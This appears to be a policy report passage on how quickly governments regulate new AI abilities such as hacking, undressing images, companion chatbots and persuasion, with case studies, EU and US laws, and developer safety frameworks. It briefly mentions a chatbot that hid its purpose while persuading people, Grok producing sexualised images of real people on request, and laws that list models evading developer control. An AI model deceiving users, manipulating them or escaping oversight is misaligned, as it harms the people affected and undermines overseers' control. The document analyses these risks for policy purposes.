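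There is somewhat better evidence that AI is helping North Koreans with deception in general. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, head of the fraud-detection company Pindrop Security, told Sabin that North Koreans had made one in 343 job applications to its customers in 2025 and one in 47 in 2026. He attributes this sevenfold rise to cheap AI tools for video and audio. Part of it could come from better detection, though, and Pindrop sells protection against such fraud.

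Rules about how exchanges secure their systems, including their AI tools, might have stopped the theft. Limits on frontier models would not have, because the hackers needed no model of their own.

### Attack against defence

A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who can then repair them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws when Anthropic announced it, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations in Project Glasswing had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June.

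Some of the flaws that AI finds had escaped people for decades. The security company AISLE used AI to find all 12 flaws announced in a January 2026 update to OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic, and some of those flaws dated from 1998. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in widely shared code that other software had already tested for millions of computing hours.

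But the defender has to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owner repairs 90. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the owner repairs 99, that chance falls to 10%. The real chance may be lower if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever searches first has the advantage. This is the best argument for giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else.

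After a flaw is found, somebody has to write and test a repair, and customers have to install it. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so hospitals and small firms that update slowly may be in more danger until they install it. A large software company can use early access to protect itself almost at once, but its customers benefit only when they update.

AI reviewers also miss flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI to check the software in its Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin. The AI missed a flaw in how two components worked together, and thieves took more than $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Even perfect code would not have protected the Binance engineer who ran a fake employer's coding test. Segal recommends running such files on a disposable virtual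 machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete after use.

### Why a longer horizon does not mean proportionally more harm

AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to obtain. Real companies have staff and software that look for intruders. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 2% chance of alerting them, an attacker would go unnoticed about half the time, but with a 10% chance per step, only about 3% of the time. A model could therefore do very well in AISI's tests and still fail against a well-defended bank, which is why AISI is adding active defences to its networks.

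The tests understate models' abilities in other ways too. AISI uses simple supporting software and a low token limit, and performance on its test networks was still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit. At the November 2026 prices of Mythos 5.2, 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes, which is little compared with what a successful theft can bring in.

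Criminals don't need 80% reliability either. If *b* is 1 in the horizon formula, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a tenth of nine-hour tasks. That success rate is poor for an employee but may be excellent for a thief with thousands of possible victims. It is much less useful to a spy who must enter one particular ministry unnoticed, since each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

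Harm also depends on what happens after a break-in. Thieves have to keep and launder the money, and nearly half of the money stolen from Binance was frozen or intercepted within days. Extortionists need victims who will pay, and a victim with good backups may refuse. Longer horizons do not directly remove these obstacles, so hacking ability could grow sixfold in a year while losses grew much less. But losses could jump in a single night, as in October 2026, when TraderTraitor took about as much as North Korea had stolen in the previous six years.

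## How long governments have taken to answer a single new ability

Governments vary widely in how quickly they change rules, and that speed determines whether the rules can keep up with an ability that grows as fast as hacking. American regulators ruled on AI-generated voices in automated phone calls 18 days after a scandal. A revision of the American policy on synthetic DNA was due within three months but took 18 months.

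A rule usually passes through five stages. Some event draws public attention to a problem, someone proposes a rule, a legislature or agency adopts it, the rule starts to apply, and authorities enforce it. A government can be quick at one stage and slow at the next.

### Ordinary rule-making in the United States

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules in the United States. They normally publish a draft, invite comments, consider them and publish a final version. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 16 such rules and found that they took about four years on average. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14.

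The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from the initial notice to the final rule, much shorter than GAO's average of 4 years. Both figures can be right, because agencies often work on a rule for years before they publish a notice, and very slow rules raise an average more than a median. If one of GAO's 16 rules took 14 years, leaving it out would lower the average to about 3.3 years. Times also vary by subject. The office that regulates air pollution typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule, while the agency that runs Medicare needs just over one. Rules with large economic effects took 3.8 years in 2016, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

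An ability that doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking, would grow sevenfold in 401 days and more than a thousandfold in four years. No one can be confident that such a trend would last four years, but even a sevenfold increase would be a large change.

In an emergency, agencies can skip some of the usual steps if they show "good cause". They issued 55 expedited rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office. These rules were less likely than other rules to report their economic effects, so the agencies gained time partly by doing less analysis.

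### A fake president's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. Ten days later the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, proposed using an existing law against such calls, according to the law firm Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. On 8 February the commission announced its ruling that the law applied to AI-generated calls, effective immediately.

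The FCC could move this fast because it only had to interpret an existing law. Since 1991 the Telephone Consumer Protection Act has restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC (2024) ruled that an AI-generated voice is artificial. According to JD Supra, a company can still use such a voice with the consent of the person it calls.

The commission had already opened an inquiry into AI and illegal calls in November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In March of that year, another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had warned that criminals were cloning people's voices to ask their relatives for money. Measured from that warning, the response took nearly 11 months.

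Enforcement took longer than the ruling. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which was illegal whether or not the voice was real. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### Undressing images

AI "undressing" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or nearly nude one. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to do this to pictures of women and children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those people presented as women.

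In mid-January, before any court or regulator had ruled, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The UK government later said in a press release that its criticism had led to the function's removal.

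The British government's quickest legal response was to activate a law that Parliament had already passed. An act that became law in the summer of 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, but that part was not yet in force. Ministers brought it into force in February 2026, about a month after the scandal, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

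A ban on the tools themselves needed a new law, though ministers had promised one before the scandal. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traces the clause to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords. Ministers could add the clause to a bill already before Parliament, which became law on 29 April. The ban covers making, adapting or supplying such a tool, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the act took effect, but parts of a large British act often start at different times, so the ban may have applied later.

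Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It already had the necessary powers because X's duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. In February, Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the developer of Grok, and announced its own tests of X and Grok (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The prime minister then promised to close the gap that left some chatbots outside the law. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was only starting to decide whether X had broken its duties.

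Part of that delay comes from steps that protect the accused company. Ofcom must let X comment on the case. If it thinks X has failed in its duties, it must publish a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. A regulator that skipped these steps might decide sooner but then lose in court.

The United States took longer to legislate on such images. In October 2023, girls at schools in Texas and New Jersey discovered that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act eight months later, and it became law in May 2025. It made publishing such images a crime immediately, but gave websites another year to set up a system to remove them within 48 hours of a request. That requirement took effect 31 months after the girls' discovery, whereas the European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images took 11 months from the Grok scandal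 to apply.

All these times look short because they are counted from a scandal. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude showed that software could turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Counted from then, Britain's ban on the tools took at least seven years, and about 93% of that time passed before the Grok scandal began. Britain restricted the sharing of such images in the meantime, so the gap in the law was only partial, but the ability to make them was public throughout.

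### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, came more slowly than the robocall ruling but faster than an average federal rule. An October 2024 lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida made the possible harm widely known. New York adopted a law in its May 2025 budget, and it took effect that November, 12 months after the lawsuit. Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

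California's law, SB 243, took two months longer. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it in October, and it applied from 1 January 2026. It has similar requirements and adds protections for children, such as measures to stop chatbots producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on an official choosing to act. But legislators will need operators' reports on how they handle suicidal users to learn whether the law works, and operators need not start reporting to the state until July 2027, almost three years after the lawsuit.

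The governor signed SB 243 the same day he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that technology companies had opposed. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He warned in his veto message that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. California had a rule within 15 months partly because the governor accepted the less demanding bill.

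These intervals also depend on which event is counted as the first. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. New York's law took effect 31 months after that report, and California's took effect after 33.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order and mail it to laboratories. Most orders are harmless, but someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from mail-order DNA. The US government did not advise suppliers to check orders until 2010, and following the advice was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

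President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to a stronger policy, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House published on 29 April 2024. Under it, agencies that fund research had 180 days to start requiring recipients to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders. The start date for buyers later moved to 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

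Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order, which had called for it within three months. The policy, which requires verified screening, will not take full effect until October 2027, 29 months after the order and 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

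The delay produced a stronger policy. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and check who the customer is. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

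The policy still does not cover people who take no federal money, who could include an attacker. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that someone could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy leaves out the many DNA-printing machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work quickly.

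The delay is more likely to have come from a new administration cancelling its predecessor's work when it had little capacity to replace it than from opposition to screening. The administration had earlier cut the departments responsible for biosecurity and was rebuilding that work by August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. No attack had occurred to force officials to hurry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a gridlocked Congress, but also support from both parties and from an industry that wants binding requirements. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

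### Models with strong hacking ability

Governments had unusually clear notice of such models from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The strongest government action followed that summer, when the United States temporarily limited exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The limits came within about four months of the announcement and no more than two months after Anthropic released the two models.

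Officials could act quickly because the restriction targeted two named products from one company, and they presumably relied on existing export-control law. But the restriction addressed only one technique for bypassing safeguards and did not apply to other companies' models. It also set no general standard for how well a model capable of hacking must resist misuse.

Lasting rules have moved more slowly. Newsroom America (2026) reported that by late November a White House AI task force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. By then, more than seven months had passed since the April announcement, long enough for hacking ability to triple at AISI's estimated rate. The recommendations bind no one until Congress or an agency acts on them.

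### Emergency bans on new drugs

When the United States bans a drug, a chemist can often alter the molecule slightly and sell a new one that the ban does not cover. In 1984 Congress therefore created a faster process that lets the attorney general ban a substance temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which uses this power, must give 30 days' notice and consider three factors: the history of the substance's abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health. A permanent ban requires it to consider eight factors. The temporary ban lasts two years, and can be extended for a third, while officials decide whether to make it permanent.

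The DEA's power to ban drugs quickly shortens only the stages after the agency decides to act. Laboratories identified synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient of cannabis, in packets of "Spice" at the end of 2008. The DEA did not give notice of a ban on five of them until November 2010, almost two years later. The ban followed three months after that, in March 2011.

In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, instead of continuing to ban variants one at a time. The ban defined the class by chemical structure and took effect 39 days after the agency gave notice. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years later. The temporary ban kept the substances illegal while legislators debated.

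A similar power over AI would be harder to use. A laboratory can establish whether a powder belongs to a banned class, but an AI model's measured ability depends on the test. GPT-5's persuasive effect, for example, nearly halved when researchers changed its instructions. Officials would need to agree on a test before they could give 30 days' notice.

### The cases in months

The table counts months from the event in the second column. A dash means that the case had no separate, dated proposal.

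| Rule | Starting event | Proposal | Adoption | Application | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Fake Biden call, January 2024 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fine after 8 months, under another law |
| UK online safety duties, applied to Grok | Grok scandal, January 2026 | Already law | Already law | Already law | No decision after 9 months |
| UK ban on undressing tools | Grok scandal, January 2026 | Before the scandal | 4 | 6 at the earliest | Prosecutions possible once it applies |
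| US law on removing intimate images | School cases, October 2023 | 8 | 19 | 31 | FTC can act from month 31 |
| New York law on companion chatbots | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Under 7 | 7 | 12 | Attorney general can act from month 12 |
| California law on companion chatbots | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 3 | 12 | 14 | Users can sue from month 14 |
| US policy on DNA orders | Presidential order, May 2025 | – | 18 (due at 3) | 29, in full | Loss of research funding |
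| US export limits on two Claude models | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Ended within weeks |
| US emergency ban on synthetic cannabinoids | Laboratory findings, late 2008 | 23 | 26 | 26 | Prosecutions possible from month 26 |

### What separates fast from slow

Existing powers seem to speed up a response most. The FCC, the officials who restricted exports and the ministers who activated Britain's offence did not have to wait for a legislature. The ban on undressing tools was also quick because a suitable bill was already before Parliament. But a power to investigate does not guarantee a quick decision, as Ofcom's case shows, and may not cover the right company.

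Visible victims make it politically harder for governments to delay. Newspapers could describe the women whom Grok's users had undressed in images and the boy whose mother sued Character.AI. Nobody could point to a victim of an unscreened DNA order, although the possible harm is far greater. Governments can still act before anyone is harmed, as the United States did when it restricted the two Claude models because of what someone might do with them.

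Officials can also act faster when they can tell whom to hold responsible. One consultant arranged the Biden calls, and one company ran Grok. Responsibility is harder to assign when thousands of accounts spread a message, or when someone modifies an open-weight model and runs it at home.

Organised opposition can weaken a rule as well as delay it, as in California. In Britain, opponents focused on the possibility of Ofcom blocking X altogether. An American official compared such a block to Russian censorship, and the leaders of two British opposition parties objected to it on free speech grounds, according to The National (2026). Few politicians wanted to defend the undressing tools themselves, and the ban on them passed within four months.

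On these criteria, a law against political persuasion by chatbots would probably be slow. Existing legal powers seldom cover arguments that are true but one-sided, and victims would be hard to identify. Any broad rule would also meet free-speech objections, which have constitutional force in the United States. There is less dispute about whether the harm from weapons-making know-how is real, but there may be no visible victims until it is too late.

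The table has too few cases to separate the effects of existing powers, visible victims, a clear offender and organised opposition. Each factor can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, more than the number of cases. Several factors also tend to occur together. The Biden calls involved an old law, a known offender and little opposition, so any of these could explain the FCC's speed.

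### Why the cases do not give a reliable average

The eight adoption times in the table average about 11 months, if the export limits count as three. That average means very little because it depends so much on which event each time is measured from. Measuring the ban on undressing tools from DeepNude instead of Grok would change its adoption time from 4 months to 82 and raise the average to 21 months.

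The choice of cases affects the estimate as much as the choice of dates. Rules attract attention when a government adopts them or misses a deadline. An average of completed rules makes governments look faster than they are, because it leaves out abilities to which a legislature never responded. A fair estimate would start with a list of new abilities, chosen without knowing how governments had reacted, and follow every one, including those that still had no rule when the study ended.

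The cases also come from two countries and include several kinds of action. Ruling on what one phrase in an old law means takes much less work than building a national system for checking DNA orders. A government can best estimate its own response time by looking at rules of the same kind, made under the same powers.

### Fast rules that change little

A quick rule may have little effect on harm. Criminals who clone a grandson's voice to ask for bail money are already breaking the law, and many operate from abroad, so the FCC's ruling gives them little new reason to stop. X announced a fix for Grok's sexualised images within days, but Reuters found that Grok still generated them on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

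The ban on fentanyl-related substances shows how a rule can succeed against its target while the wider harm grows. New variants became less common after 2018, but deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022. The ban may still have prevented deaths, since the new variants could have added to that total. To find out how many, researchers would have to estimate what dealers would have sold without the ban.

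## What laws on advanced AI cover, and how they can be revised

The fentanyl ban and the robocall ruling each dealt with one problem after it had appeared, whereas general laws on advanced AI are meant to cover dangerous abilities before anyone has been harmed. Whether a new ability is covered depends on which dangers the law lists and who can change the list. Nearly every list includes weapons and hacking, but many leave out persuasion.

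### The EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

The European Commission published a blueprint for regulating AI in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the EU's AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a program that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models.

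Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single intended use because it could write an essay, debug software or argue about politics. Some negotiators had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI, but now the negotiators had to agree on rules for it while still arguing about the rest of the law. The table counts months from ChatGPT's release.

| Date | Event | Months from ChatGPT |
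|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its draft | −19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a compromise | 12 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 20 |
| February 2025 | First bans apply, including the one on manipulation | 26 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 60 |
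| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products apply | 68 |

The last two dates were postponed. The act was originally due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and those inside other products from August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the EU was changing the act before its central duties for high-risk systems had applied.

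The amending law took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment and warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause. The amendment also added the bans on undressing tools and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The EU can therefore revise the act fairly quickly, although much of this revision gave companies more time to comply.

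The delay affects the rules on persuasion. The act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, so from August 2026 a European campaign using a chatbot like the one in Wisconsin would have needed a system with documentation, risk management and human oversight. Those duties now start in December 2027, after the French presidential election due that spring. Separate EU rules on political advertising already apply, but they mainly require advertisers to disclose who paid and how they chose their audience.

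### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show that four conditions are met.

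1. The system used one of these techniques.
2. The technique was meant to distort people's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm to somebody, or was reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, and negotiators made it broader than the Commission's 2021 draft. The draft covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm, while the final version also covers open deception and serious financial loss.

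An AI system that lies to people to get their savings would probably meet all four conditions. The chatbot that secretly argued about a basic income for eight weeks is a harder case, because it hid its purpose but barely changed opinions, and a regulator would struggle to find a harmful decision it caused. A chatbot that wins an argument by listing 37 accurate facts would probably not meet even the first condition.

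The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the ban on these practices began to apply. The guidelines treat persuasion as lawful if it is open and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts could interpret the ban differently.

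### Models with systemic risk and the code of practice

The act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

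A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to meet these duties. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply. According to Georgetown University's CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

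The code defines harmful manipulation more broadly than Article 5 does. Its definition covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A company has to consider this danger before release, when there are no victims and no proof that a particular person took a harmful decision.

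Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the text of the code, sets out how companies should do this. For each of the four risks, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and estimates when one of its models will pass the next tier. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed part of the model's ability or the model improves afterwards. It must reassess its whole approach every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities change materially.

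These provisions address much of the worry about a narrow capability, because a company has to track persuasion separately from its model's general level. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers. One might treat an average persuasive effect of 15 points as dangerous, while another might set the threshold at 30. Both could comply with the code if they could justify their choices to the AI Office, and there is no agreed scale for judging which is right.

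### What the Commission can change by itself

The act lets the Commission amend some parts through "delegated acts", which do not need a full vote of Parliament and the member states. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and the criteria for deciding which other models have systemic risk. It can also add high-risk uses, but only within areas the act already lists, such as employment and elections. Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

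The Commission cannot use a delegated act to add or reword a ban in Article 5. It must review the list of bans every year, but if it finds a gap, it can only propose a law, so the bans on undressing tools had to go through Parliament. If experiments showed that a new form of persuasion was dangerous but did not deceive anyone, banning it would probably also require a new law.

The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, which might help with models like the small Llama that became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. But the definition of systemic risk refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company could argue that a model that excels only at persuasion does not qualify.

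The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would exempt the less capable models, but it would also make a small, specialised model even more likely to fall below it. The experts suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability, among other tools.

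They also wanted the code reviewed at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". They warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, because its few staff were always working to urgent deadlines. The office could therefore notice evidence of an emergency too late to act on it.

### California and New York

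California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Its author expanded a narrower bill into this measure in July 2025, following recommendations from experts convened by the governor, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It took effect less than six months later, in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so this is another case where rules were adopted quickly partly because they required less.

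Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
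- evading the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not on this list. A chatbot that swung an election would cause neither deaths nor loss of property. If a chatbot harmed thousands of distressed users in separate conversations, those harms would not count as a single incident. The closest item to persuasion is theft, which includes theft by false pretences. An AI system that acted alone and swindled 50,000 people out of $20,000 each would take $1 billion, but this would meet the definition only if a court treated all the frauds as one incident.

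The definition also leaves out some hacking. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people approved a handful of important decisions in each attack. If such a campaign destroyed $1 billion of property, a developer could argue that the law did not cover it because there had been meaningful human oversight. Under the EU's code, the developer would still have to consider the risk.

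New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's SB 53, and both laws require the harm to come from a "single incident", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. States have kept legislating even though the White House wants a single national framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

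Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the European one and would exclude even GPT-4o.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, and only the legislature can change any of these definitions. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add detail through regulations, but the office can't change the definitions in the statute. Legislators in either state would therefore have to vote again to cover persuasion.

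### Three proposals in Congress

The US Congress began to act on a general AI law after a sharp advance in one ability, hacking. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support a draft bill negotiated with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that they introduced the bill's core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft came out. The introduction came three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

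The draft differed from the state laws in ways that matter for slow or scattered harms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and developers would have had to report some critical safety incidents in which nobody had yet been hurt. These reports could give officials evidence earlier.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals but no law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

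- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice permanent.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

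One sponsor of the SAFE AI Act says it would be "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If an agency writes the standards, it can revise them without going back to Congress. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. An ability that doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking, would grow 14-fold in that time.

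The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. These orders would partly fill the gap until the new system of tests existed, but the secretary would have to recognise the danger without those tests. Emergency orders are also better suited to a model that can hack into power stations than to one slightly more persuasive than its predecessor.

Hashim and colleagues stress another provision, which would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This would slow the growth of abilities, whereas most proposals try to speed up the government's response. If hacking ability doubled every 12 months instead of every 4.7, it would grow less than threefold in 18 months. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to measure growth inside companies and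 choose which abilities to measure.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Like California's law, the draft leaves out persuasion. If Congress enacted this list, it would have to pass another law to add persuasion later.

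### Developers' own frameworks

Companies can revise their own safety rules whenever they like. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories the company would track, alongside hacking, weapons and models' ability to act independently. A model would reach the top level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

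OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025, 18 months after Sam Altman had predicted superhuman persuasion. The new framework tracked only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI's ability to improve itself. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

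Evidence from outside the laboratory partly supports this decision. Campaign chatbots have received few replies, the influence operations OpenAI has reported achieved little, and no known case of AI persuasion comes close to that level of severity. A shift in public opinion also usually takes longer than a cyberattack and may be easier to reverse.

But OpenAI's replacements serve a different purpose from the category. A ban on campaigning restricts customers, and an investigation usually starts after somebody has misused a model. Neither would show OpenAI before release that a model had become more persuasive. OpenAI dropped the category only weeks after it released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than its predecessor.

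Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition included a threshold that the company later used to judge Gemini 3 Pro and that was still exploratory in 2026. It said it wanted to put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people.

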